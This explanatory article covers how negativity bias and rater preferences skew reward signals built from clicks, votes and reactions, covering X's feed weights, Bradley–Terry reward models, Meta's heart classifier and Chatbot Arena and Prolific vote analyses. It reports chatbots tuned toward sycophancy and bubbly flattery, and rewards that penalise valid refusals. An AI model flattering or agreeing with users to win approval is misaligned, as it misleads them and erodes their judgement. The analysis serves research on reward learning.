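# How negativity bias in human responses skews reward signals learned from people

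## How people's responses become a reward signal

Negativity bias is the tendency to give negative things more weight than positive things of equal strength. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers build many AI systems to increase a reward signal, a number derived from what people click, share, rate and prefer. If those people give extra weight to threats and bad news, the reward signal may have the same bias, and a system tuned to increase it may show or write more grim material than anyone intended. Ratings can also lean the opposite way, toward answers with a pleasant tone.

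Social media companies rank feeds by the actions they expect a viewer to take. Chatbot developers fit either a scoring network to people's choices between two answers or a classifier to reactions such as a thumbs-up or a heart.

### Feeds that rank by predicted actions

The social network X, then still named Twitter, published its ranking formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, described it as a well-known template. For each viewer and post, a model predicts the probability of every action the viewer might take. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

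score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × probability that this viewer takes it)

Engagement signals, such as likes, replies and time spent, are records of behaviour that a platform uses to rank content. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. The predictions behind these scores draw on a post's author, the author's network, the text, the first reactions and thousands of other inputs, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

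In August 2026 X released the weights it was then using. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), listed them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
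| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, concluded from the positive weights that the ranking mainly serves to drive shares. The negative weight on a report is 468 times as large as the weight on a like, but the weights multiply probabilities, not counts, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. That misreading spread so quickly that X's developers added a correction the day after the release. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. At exactly a thousandth of the like rate, the report term removes a little under half of what the like term adds. The weight is large because reports are rare, so its size alone is not evidence of negativity bias.

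X also keeps changing the weights. By early December 2026, the penalty for "not interested" had grown to −55.72 and the weight of a like to 0.708, according to one user's reading of the code (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). The penalty then equaled about 79 likes, down from about 86 in August.

Human bias enters this formula through the probabilities. If hostile posts draw more replies, the model will predict more replies for hostile posts. The company decides how much a reply counts and which actions to predict. In 2023 Narayanan welcomed the absence of "dwell time", the seconds a viewer pauses on a post, arguing that rewarding it would amplify "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". By the January 2026 release, described in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, dwell time was among the predicted actions.

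### Reward models fitted to pairwise votes

A chatbot writes new text, so its developers need a way to score answers nobody has seen before. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, often following guidelines the developer wrote. The developer then uses these choices to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

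The link between votes and numbers is normally the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A. The chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make people's votes as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so the rewards have no natural zero, and a score of −3 is bad only if other answers to the same prompt score higher.

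The formula doesn't distinguish good reasons for a vote from bad ones. Suppose voters judge each answer by its quality plus a bonus b for every unit of cheerfulness. With enough votes and a flexible enough network, the fitted reward will be quality plus the same bonus b. If voters favor alarming statements instead, the reward will include a bonus for those. More votes from the same kind of voter make the estimate of b more precise but don't remove the bonus.

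Finally, the developer tunes the chatbot to raise its score, often with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and tunes the chatbot on the votes themselves. Christian and colleagues note that it captures equivalent preferences, so the chatbot still picks up the voters' leanings.

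### Classifiers fitted to reactions

Pairwise votes cost money and come mostly from hired raters, whereas ordinary users react to individual answers for free. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can attach to a message from the company's chatbot. They chose it partly because it was associated with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

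Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The team assembled a million examples, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up 10%, and trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer would get one. The training loss was binary cross-entropy, which for a predicted probability p is −log p if the answer got a heart and −log(1 − p) if it did not. The estimate then served as a reward in the tuning runs, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside a helpfulness reward with a fixed weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a fixed weight of 0.3.

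The zeros in such data are ambiguous. An answer without a heart may have annoyed or bored its reader, or helped them so well that they closed the app. Hearts are more common in some kinds of exchange, including personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversation with the chatbot, and people often use one to end a chat warmly. A classifier of this kind estimates how likely an answer is to get a heart, which is narrower than estimating how good the answer is.

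### How optimisation enlarges a leaning

Developers rarely let a model chase reward without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a setting β fixes the price of moving. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible model under this arrangement has a simple form. Its probability for an answer y is

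π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β makes movement cheap and optimisation strong. (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use β for the inverse quantity, so in their formulas a large β means strong optimisation.)

If the starting model writes warm and plain versions of an answer equally often, and 60% of voters prefer the warm one, Bradley–Terry gives the warm version a lead of about 0.41. At β = 1, the tuned model writes the warm version 60% of the time, matching the vote. At β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, even though the votes are the same.

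The same reasoning covers any feature of an answer, such as its length, its gloominess or its agreement with the user. Let g(y) measure the feature. Its average under the tuned model is the starting model's average of g × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Since Z is itself the starting model's average of exp(r/β), subtracting the old average of g leaves a covariance:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

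Shapira and colleagues proved the rule while explaining sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user instead of being accurate. When optimisation is weak, the change is roughly Cov(g, r)/β. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, this equals p(1 − p)/β times the gap in average reward between answers with the feature and answers without it, where p is the share of starting answers that have it. If 20% of starting answers contain a grim warning, and those answers score 0.3 higher on average than the rest, the share rises to about 25% at β = 1.

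A feature can covary with reward even if nobody wanted it. If grim answers happen to be more detailed and voters like detail, tuning will make answers grimmer as well as more detailed. Tuning has little effect on a feature that the starting model almost never or almost always produces, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Shapira and colleagues point out that averages can also mislead under strong optimisation, because a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the exponential and reverse the direction of the change.

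They prove a matching result for best-of-N selection, in which the system draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A feature becomes more common if it is over-represented among the top-scoring answers, and as N grows, the selected answers tend to come from a smaller, higher-scoring group. Best-of-N selection also describes a feed more closely, because a feed only picks from existing posts.

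### The forms of negativity bias

Which features people overweight is a matter for psychology. The psychologists Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), divided the bias into four forms:

- Negative potency: losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good.
- Steeper negative gradients: dread of an operation grows faster as the day approaches than eagerness for a holiday does.
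- Negativity dominance: a cockroach that touches a delicious meal ruins it, and no delicacy can rescue a plate of cockroaches.
- Negative differentiation: people have a richer and more varied vocabulary for bad things than for good ones.

Potency and dominance are easy to confuse. Suppose that for some person, losing $100 is as bad as winning $150 is good. The extra $50 already accounts for potency. If the person still feels worse off after both events together, that is dominance, because the combination is more negative than the sum of its parts. Rozin and Royzman thought dominance was the most robust form of the bias, and called the evidence for steeper gradients "minimal but provocative". They also accepted that the bias has exceptions and that there are enough positive biases to fill a book.

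Dominance matters especially for pairwise votes, because a voter judges each answer as a whole. One blunt or frightening sentence may cause an answer to lose despite three good paragraphs, and the reward model receives no record of which sentence caused the loss.

### Negative content and negative verdicts

"Negative" can describe the material or a person's response to it. Negative content is grim, hostile or threatening. A negative verdict is a person's disapproval of any material, cheerful or grim, expressed as a thumbs-down, a block or a lost vote. The same sensitivity to bad things can raise the reward for negative content when the signal records attention and lower it when the signal records approval.

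Under X's August weights, likes and replies raise a post's score, and "not interested" responses lower it. A hypothetical calm post has a 6% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested". Its score from these terms is 0.030 + 0.025 − 0.043, or about 0.012. An infuriating post with a 2% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.3% chance of "not interested" scores higher, at 0.010 + 0.150 − 0.130, or about 0.030. But if its chance of "not interested" rises by a tenth of a percentage point, to 0.4%, its score drops below zero and the calm post scores higher.

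In the chatbot data, Han and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, since users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request. People disliked what they read, so the reward fell even when the refusal was right.

### When the weight is excessive

A reward signal is skewed if it gives too much or too little weight to valence, which is how good or bad something is or feels. Judging this requires a standard for the right weight, and there are several candidates.

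One standard is equal strength, meaning that a bad item should count for as much as a good item of the same size. This standard is part of the definition of the bias, but it is hard to apply outside a few domains. Rozin and Royzman observed that testing strength directly requires a common scale, such as money, weight or temperature. A headline about a bank failure has no obvious positive equivalent. They suggest alternatives, such as checking whether a positive counterpart has any effect at all. In one study they cite, economic downturns reduced the vote for a sitting American president's party, while upturns barely increased it.

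Another standard is what people want on reflection, judged by their stated preferences (what they say they want when asked) rather than by what they click. A researcher quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* drew this contrast between deliberate thought about what to read and the "knee-jerk reaction" that users learn from feeds. This standard doesn't require deciding how much good offsets a given amount of bad. But it does depend on people knowing what they want and reporting it honestly, and someone may ask for more science coverage and then never read it.

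Another measure is the value of the information. A piece of news deserves attention in proportion to what a person can gain or avoid by knowing it. Rozin and Royzman credit the psychologist Guido Peeters and colleagues with observing that bad events are rarer than good ones but more urgent, so it makes sense to expect good events while watching for dangerous ones. On this view, a reward signal could give bad news several times the weight of good news without being skewed.

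A single item can meet one standard and fail another. A flood warning gets far more attention than an equally confident forecast of sunshine. That looks excessive if equally strong good and bad news should get equal attention, but people downstream would ask for the warning and are safer for having it. A lurid report of a crime in a distant city may draw just as many clicks from readers who can do nothing about it and would rather not have seen it.

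## The case that learned rewards inherit people's negativity bias

The argument that learned rewards inherit negativity bias rests on people's tendency to notice bad things more readily than good ones and give them more weight. Because most people share this tendency, it remains when a developer pools thousands of clicks or votes, whereas individual mistakes largely cancel out. A reward fitted to the pooled responses then includes a bonus for negative content. Training a system to increase that reward can turn a small bonus into a large change in what the system shows or writes.

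### The evidence that bad outweighs good

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, by Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), compared the effects of good and bad events across everyday moods, close relationships, learning, first impressions and many other areas of psychology. By "stronger" they meant that bad things have larger, more consistent, more varied or longer-lasting effects than good things of the same type. In one study they cite, people who had a bad day tended to have lower well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the day after. Another found that living close together made two people more likely to become friends, but raised their chance of becoming enemies even more.

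The review's main strength is its breadth. Its authors started from about 100 replies to an email sent to a society of psychologists instead of searching the literature systematically, an approach that can easily miss studies that found no difference. They cared more about agreement between fields than about the quality of the evidence in each one. They also admit that some of the comparisons are uneven, since nobody can show that winning a lottery is as big an event as becoming paralysed. They found the studies that matched good and bad events in size more convincing.

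According to Baumeister and colleagues, several good events can outweigh one bad event, and good events are more common, so bad events need not have the greater effect overall. A ranking system can remove this numerical advantage because it scores posts one at a time. If each grim post scores slightly higher than a comparable cheerful one, the feed can contain far more grim posts than its users would come across by chance.

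Stronger statistical evidence comes from research on meetings between members of different social groups. *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) combined 936 effects from 238 samples, with 152,985 participants. The main analysis used one effect from each sample. Bad encounters correlated more strongly with increased prejudice against the other group (0.37) than good encounters did with reduced prejudice (0.23). The difference is clear on average, but results varied so much between studies that a new study could easily find the opposite. About 85% of the samples came from surveys taken at a single point in time, which can't show whether bad encounters make people prejudiced or prejudiced people have, or remember, more bad encounters.

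The gap between bad and good encounters was larger when people could opt out. In studies that people were free to decline, the effect was 0.42 for bad encounters and 0.26 for good ones. In studies that people could hardly avoid, for instance because an institution ran them, the effects were 0.11 and 0.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Only seven samples of bad encounters came from these hard-to-avoid studies, so the comparison is tentative.

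Paolini and colleagues explain the pattern with a model by Jerker Denrell. People come back after a pleasant first meeting, and further meetings give them a more varied and moderate impression. They stay away after an unpleasant one, so nothing corrects the first impression. This produces a negativity bias even if a person gives every experience the same weight. Avoidance is probably not the whole explanation, because the team used seven other measures of how freely people could choose, and on five of them the bias also appeared where choice was restricted.

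Which explanation is right matters for reward signals. Any bias that comes from people walking away after a bad experience should be weaker in pairwise votes, because hired raters have to compare both answers even if one is unpleasant. But a chatbot's ordinary users can leave after one bad conversation, and the developer then gets no more reactions from them.

### Negative arguments carry over

A voter who compares two long answers has to combine many good and bad points into one judgement. In *Dwelling on the bad*, Burns, Pothos and White (2025) reanalysed four earlier experiments and ran two new ones to study how people do this with arguments, advertisements and emails.

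In one of the earlier experiments, 299 people recruited online read arguments for and against changing a habit, then rated how likely an average American would be to make the change. Burns and colleagues compared ratings made after reading one argument alone with ratings made after reading the opposing argument and then that one. A negative first argument shifted the final rating in its direction more than a positive one did.

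The negative arguments gained weight when people combined them with positive ones, which fits the pattern that Rozin and Royzman call negativity dominance. The team checked whether the negative arguments were simply better. Every argument came first and second equally often, so negative arguments that were merely stronger would have lowered the average rating after one argument as much as the average after two. Instead, the average fell by 0.59 points on a 21-point scale between the first rating and the second. Among people who gave a rating only at the end, the average was a full point lower than the average after one argument.

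The bias also appeared when people weren't asked to combine anything. In one of the new experiments, 233 people rated the tone of emails, some of which were ambiguous, such as a manager's request to discuss "your recent work". Ratings of an ambiguous email shifted more when it came right after a harsh email than right after a friendly one, even though people had rated the harsh and friendly emails as about equally extreme. The effect was small. Whether the earlier email was harsh or friendly explained about 1% of the variation in how far ratings shifted.

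In the other new experiment, half of the 190 participants judged how a person would feel about each argument, and the other half judged logically how likely the person was to adopt the new behaviour. Negative arguments had about one point more pull than positive ones in the first group, but the difference disappeared in the second. Many developers give their raters guidelines, and asking for reasoned judgement in them might weaken the bias before it reaches the reward model. The evidence so far is one experiment, with arguments about questions such as whether to change how a town handles its trash, and Burns and colleagues call for more tests.

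They also limit their conclusion to information that doesn't concern the reader personally. Other researchers have found that people pay less attention to bad news about themselves, such as evidence that they are less attractive than they assumed. A person who asks a chatbot to assess their business plan may therefore respond differently from someone reading about a stranger's trash collection.

### Losses weigh more in choices than in feelings

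Loss aversion is negativity bias applied to outcomes that people can count, usually money. Economists measure it with a coefficient, λ, which is the weight a person gives a loss divided by the weight they give an equal gain. In the simplest version, someone with a λ of 2 would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win more than $200.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists lower estimates from an earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies of financial gambles (1.31) and from one of 33 studies of consumers' brand choices (1.49 or 1.73, depending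 on the model).

Some of the effect may come from how researchers design the gambles. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe a review of 24 studies that offered an equal chance of winning or losing the same amount, only four of which found loss-averse choices. They also describe experiments by Walasek and Stewart in which people were loss averse when gains ran up to $40 and losses only up to $20, but not when both had the same range. However, Brown and colleagues found that few features of a study's design made much difference to its estimate. The average is well above 1 in all of these meta-analyses, so loss aversion probably exists in many settings, but a single figure of about 2 doesn't show how much it depends on the choices people face.

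The extra weight people give to losses also depends on whether they are reporting feelings or making decisions. In *Models of Affective Decision Making*, Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016) asked 56 people in London how they felt, or expected to feel, about winning or losing amounts between £0.20 and £12. On average, losses affected their feelings no more than equal gains did. The same people also made about 300 choices between gambles and certain amounts, and in these choices their feelings about losses counted for more than their feelings about gains. This happened only when they had to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. Two further studies by the team gave the same results. *Reference-Point Theory* calls the evidence on feelings from other research "decidedly mixed". Some studies found that losses had more emotional impact, some found no difference, and some found that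 gains had more.

The way a developer collects judgements could therefore affect how much bias they contain. In a pairwise vote, people choose between two answers by weighing their good and bad points, whereas a heart or a thumbs-up is a reaction to a single answer. If people treat answers as they treat money, votes would contain more negativity bias than reactions, even when both come from the same people. Researchers have also asked language models to rate gains and losses, but those ratings reflect much besides what human voters prefer.

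### When good things hit just as hard

In the British Psychological Society interview *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, Baumeister recalled looking hard for real exceptions to that greater power and finding none. He added that other researchers had since told him they hoped to find one, but that the exceptions "never seem to materialise".

Evaluative conditioning is a good place to look for negativity bias. In these experiments, people repeatedly see a neutral image, such as a triangle, together with something pleasant or unpleasant, such as a kitten or a snake, and come to like or dislike the triangle. Sperlich and Unkelbach, in *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, reanalysed data from a meta-analysis of such experiments and found no sign that unpleasant images have the stronger effect.

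The researchers suspected that the usual design removes the bias by showing equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant images. In everyday life bad things are rarer, and rare things stand out. Their first set of new studies, with 785 participants, varied the mix. In-Mind's *Negativity Bias* describes the design of two of their experiments, in which one group saw four shapes with pleasant images and one with an unpleasant image, and the other group saw the reverse. The single unpleasant image had more effect than each of the four unpleasant images did in the other group, but being the only one of its kind increased a pleasant image's effect just as clearly. Rarity may still not be the only cause of negativity bias, since these experiments don't rule out an inborn sensitivity to threats.

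If rarity matters this much, the bonus for negative content should shrink as that content becomes more common. A grim answer stands out when a chatbot is nearly always cheerful, whereas a kind post would stand out in a feed full of outrage and get the bonus for rarity. This would slow the spread of negative content, provided the developer keeps collecting new responses. A reward model trained only once, on votes from a time when grim answers were rare, would keep giving them the same bonus however common they became.

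### Why a shared leaning survives averaging

The Bradley–Terry rule makes it possible to separate a shared leaning from ordinary error. Let q(A) be the quality of answer A, let n(A) measure how negative its content is, and let b_k be the extra credit that voter k gives for each unit of negativity. Then

P(voter k picks A over B) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + b_k × (n(A) − n(B)))

where σ is the logistic function. A positive b_k means that the voter favors negative content beyond whatever it adds to quality, and a negative b_k means that the voter penalises it.

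Careless voting, by contrast, shrinks the differences between answers without favoring one kind of answer over another. Suppose answer A leads by 1, so that careful voters pick it 73% of the time, and one vote in ten is a coin toss. A's share drops to about 71%, and its fitted lead drops from 1 to about 0.89.

Opposite leanings also cancel. If half the voters have a b_k of 0.3 and the other half have −0.3, a negative answer and an equally good neutral one each get half the votes. But a leaning that most voters share stays in the total. If the average b_k is 0.12, an answer that is one unit more negative than an equally good rival gets about 53% of the votes.

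More data makes this tilt easier to see. With 100 votes on such pairs, chance typically moves the result by five percentage points in either direction, which is enough to hide the tilt. With 10,000, chance typically moves it by only half a point, and the fitted reward settles at roughly q + 0.12n.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example of a shift of the same size in its discussion of bias caused by the state raters are in when they judge. A change from 50% to 53% could arise if three votes in ten were each ten percentage points more likely to go one way. This hardly matters on a single pair, but if it recurs across a whole class of prompts, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to the words and phrasing the affected raters favored.

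*BA-DPO* (2026) adds a bias term for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula and proves that estimating and subtracting each rater's bias can work only in part. Suppose Ana overrates warnings by 0.2, Ben overrates them by 0.1, and the true reward gives warnings no bonus. Their votes would look the same if warnings deserved a bonus of 0.1, Ana overrated them by 0.1, and Ben judged them correctly. If enough raters overlap in what they judge, their votes show that Ana favors warnings more than Ben does, but they don't show the group's average bias.

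So a developer can't tell from the votes whether a popular kind of warning is valuable or merely overrated. That requires some outside standard, such as what people want on reflection or how useful the information proves to be. Shapira and colleagues make a related distinction. If a reward comes from an objective check, such as whether a program passes its tests, a tilt means that someone designed the check badly. A reward learned from preferences is supposed to reflect what people prefer, so a tilt may simply record the voters' leaning.

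Shapira and colleagues measure a leaning toward agreement using pairs of answers in which only one agrees with the user. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, their statistic is the average log-odds of a vote for the agreeing answer. When optimisation is weak, its sign shows whether tuning will produce more agreement. The same calculation would work for pairs in which only one answer is grim, and a positive average would mean that tuning pushes the chatbot toward grim answers.

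Feeds absorb a shared leaning without the Bradley–Terry rule, through their predictions of clicks and replies, and more accurate predictions reproduce it more faithfully.

### How a 2% advantage grows

Suppose a system writes two drafts of a headline for the same story. They are equally good, but one is more negative and gets 2% more clicks, for instance from 5.1% of viewers instead of 5.0%. The developer uses the logarithm of the click-through rate as the reward, so the negative draft's reward is higher by log 1.02, or about 0.02.

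The formula for the tuned model multiplies each draft's starting probability by exp(r/β). In the ratio between the two drafts, the constant Z cancels, which leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(log(1.02)/β) = old odds × 1.02^(1/β)

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. If the starting model writes the two drafts equally often, the tuned model behaves as follows:

| β | Odds of the negative draft multiply by | Its share of the two drafts |
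|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 7.2 | 88% |

At β = 0.02, a difference too small for a reader to notice makes the system write the negative draft almost three times as often as the calm one.

These figures depend on the units of the reward. If the developer used the click-through rate itself instead of its logarithm, the gap between 5.1% and 5.0% would be only 0.001, and at β = 0.02 the odds would rise by just 5%. We therefore can't tell much from β about how strongly a system optimises without also knowing how widely its rewards vary.

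Optimisation enlarges other differences too. If the calm draft were better written and this brought it 5% more clicks, it would get more clicks overall despite the negative draft's 2% advantage. Optimising at β = 0.02 would then cut the odds of the negative draft to about a quarter of their starting value. A small negativity bias therefore has the most influence when drafts are otherwise nearly equal. Such close matches may be common when a model writes many versions of one headline, and less common when a feed chooses between posts on different subjects.

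### From psychology to clicks and votes

The psychological studies give good reason to expect that bad things often affect people more than comparable good things. They give less reason to expect this everywhere, because the effect varied with the mix of good and bad, the instructions people received and their freedom to leave. The mathematics of averaging and optimisation is sound under its assumptions, but it applies equally to a positivity bias. The case therefore depends on the sign and size of the bias b in real clicks and votes, and none of these studies measured either.

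Negative content can affect people more without earning more reward. A frightening answer may affect a voter more than a reassuring one and lose the vote for that reason. In Denrell's model, people respond to a bad experience by staying away, and a user who closes the app produces no further clicks. A loss-aversion coefficient of 1.96 also doesn't imply that a grim post gets twice as many clicks as a cheerful one, because the coefficient compares amounts of money within one person's choice.

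Evidence on whether negativity attracts clicks has to come from experiments that show similar readers different wordings of the same story, so that the effect of tone isn't confused with the importance of the news. For chatbots, researchers would need votes on pairs of equally accurate answers that differ in how negative they are. Even if the learned reward clearly favours negative content, users may not see more of it, because a company may combine that reward with others or optimise for it only weakly. To find out, researchers have to compare what the same system shows or writes with and without the learned reward.

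## The case that ratings of AI answers reward a pleasant tone instead

People rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, whereas they click on a headline before reading the story. The answer is also often about them, such as their essay, their symptoms or a family argument, while the story is often about someone else. Alarm can attract clicks to a headline, but it doesn't help an answer in this way because the person is already reading, and anyone who dislikes the answer can mark it down.

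On this view, raters give a bonus for warmth, praise and agreement, so the bonus b for negative content in the voting formula would be below zero.

However, an answer's tone, its content and its agreement with the user can vary independently. A chatbot can break bad news kindly, and it can side with a furious user in furious language. Evidence that voters like cheerful wording therefore doesn't by itself show that they punish bad news.

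### Tone and votes on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena, the organisation behind the site, tested in 2025 whether tone affected the votes. It used one of Google's Gemini models to sort the chatbots' side of each conversation into five categories. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and encouraging, "neutral" meant calm and factual, "negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. Arena instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or grim the subject was, so a kind explanation of a fatal disease could count as positive.

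Arena then added tone and the number of emojis to a logistic regression that already included length and formatting. In outline, the regression takes this form:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + sum over features of (coefficient × difference between the answers in that feature)

A positive coefficient means that a feature goes with more votes than the two models' general strength would predict. Positive tone had a clearly positive coefficient, which stayed strong when Arena removed the formatting features. Neutral and negative tones had negative coefficients. After the adjustment, the expressive models Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the rankings and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

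The simple win rates are less orderly:

| Tone of the answer | Wins against neutral | Wins against negative |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | 78% |
| Very negative | 54% | 65% |

Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Arena suspects that very negative answers do well because of requests such as "Roast me", where the user asks for an insult. Recalculating the rates without those requests would test this. If Arena is right, the 54% mostly reflects chatbots following instructions. Otherwise, voters may like expressiveness of any kind, and a preference for pleasantness would explain only part of their votes.

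Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 64% win rate means a reward lead of about 0.58. If tone alone produced that lead, a model that initially wrote very positive and neutral answers equally often would write the very positive version more than 99% of the time after tuning at β = 0.1.

Tone alone probably doesn't explain why positive answers win more often. The win rates compare answers from different models, and the better models may also be warmer. The regression adjusts for each model's average strength, but not for the quality of each answer. A model may sound enthusiastic when it has a complete solution and curt when it has none, so voters who cared only about the solution would still seem to reward enthusiasm. Arena warns that a link between positivity and quality could confound its results.

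### What flattery is worth in votes

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers a broader group of voters. Prolific, which recruits people for research, had 23,707 members of the British and American public talk to pairs of anonymous models about whatever they liked and compare them. By June 2026 they had cast 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models. Language models scored the conversations for features such as sycophancy. For each feature, Prolific calculated an odds ratio, the factor by which an answer's odds of winning multiply when its advantage in that feature grows by one standard deviation.

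| Feature | All votes pooled | Adjusted for each model's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In an otherwise even match, a ratio of 1.12 gives the more sycophantic answer about 53% of the votes, and a ratio of 1.33 gives it 57%. Tuning at β = 0.1 would widen this gap, multiplying the odds of the sycophantic answer by about 3 for the smaller ratio and about 17 for the larger. Prolific warns that a developer who trains on the pooled votes would be optimizing for a sycophancy bonus more than twice its real size.

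Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to differences between models, and blames "weak models that happen to be sycophantic". But if the sycophantic models were weak, they would lose more often, and adjusting for strength would raise the ratio. The ratio fell, so the models that scored higher on sycophancy must, on the whole, have won more often. The adjusted figure is safer either way, because it accounts for how good each model generally is.

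The votes also limit how far this view holds. The more effective answer won without help from length or flattery about 2.5 times as often as a less effective but longer or more flattering answer won. Prolific found that the top models differed from the rest in how engaging and complete their answers were, but little in tone. But reasoning models finished in the bottom half because people found them careful and clinical, even though their answers scored highly for helpfulness and trustworthiness. Surface appeal also decides more contests as models become more alike, and its share rose from 6.6% toward 9% between mid-2025 and 2026.

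Experiments give firmer evidence that people rate answers more highly for agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,604 people to a chatbot that took the user's side or one that didn't. Half read an exchange about an invented dispute in which most people thought the user was wrong, and the other half discussed a real conflict of their own. In both studies, people rated the agreeing chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends.

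In the study of invented disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the answer sounded human or machine-like, and the effects of agreement held in both styles. Agreement can therefore raise ratings even when the answer sounds machine-like. But a machine-like answer isn't the same as a plain one, so the experiment doesn't show how much cheerfulness adds.

People still prefer an agreeing chatbot when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave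 the most useful advice.

The preference for a pleasant tone has a limit. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared answers that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirming answers than for critical ones, but fell once the answers became sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found something similar with chatbot personas. An ordinary model got the highest average satisfaction, 4.41 out of 5, and an "objective" persona got 3.76. But the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic on the same researchers' tests, so its high score doesn't show that people prefer neutral answers.

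*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates excitement, fawning and uncritical agreement in people's impressions of a chatbot. People who found a chatbot more excited tended to trust it more and think its information was better, with correlations of about 0.25. They tended to trust it less if they found it more fawning (around −0.3). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to either judgement. These correlations are between one person's impressions of one chatbot, so they can't show which impression came first. They do suggest that penalizing agreement, one of the proposed corrections, could still leave bubbly wording rewarded.

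Reward models can also go wrong when people like friendliness only up to a point. If most of the training votes compare cold answers with mildly friendly ones, the model may learn that friendlier is always better. Strong optimisation then makes the chatbot friendlier than people would accept.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta tested how training a chatbot on people's reactions changes its behaviour. They tuned three versions of a chatbot, each with a different weight on hearts, randomly assigned users to the versions, and counted the hearts each version received over at least a million prompts.

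The version with no weight on hearts received about 1,000 hearts per million messages. A weight of 0.1 raised this by 9.7%, to about 1,097, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, to about 1,280. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

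The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. A sentiment classifier detected it, and the researchers saw more exclamation marks when they read the answers. One answer that the heart classifier scored highly included the phrase "keep shining your light". Length barely changed, so longer answers don't explain the extra hearts. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

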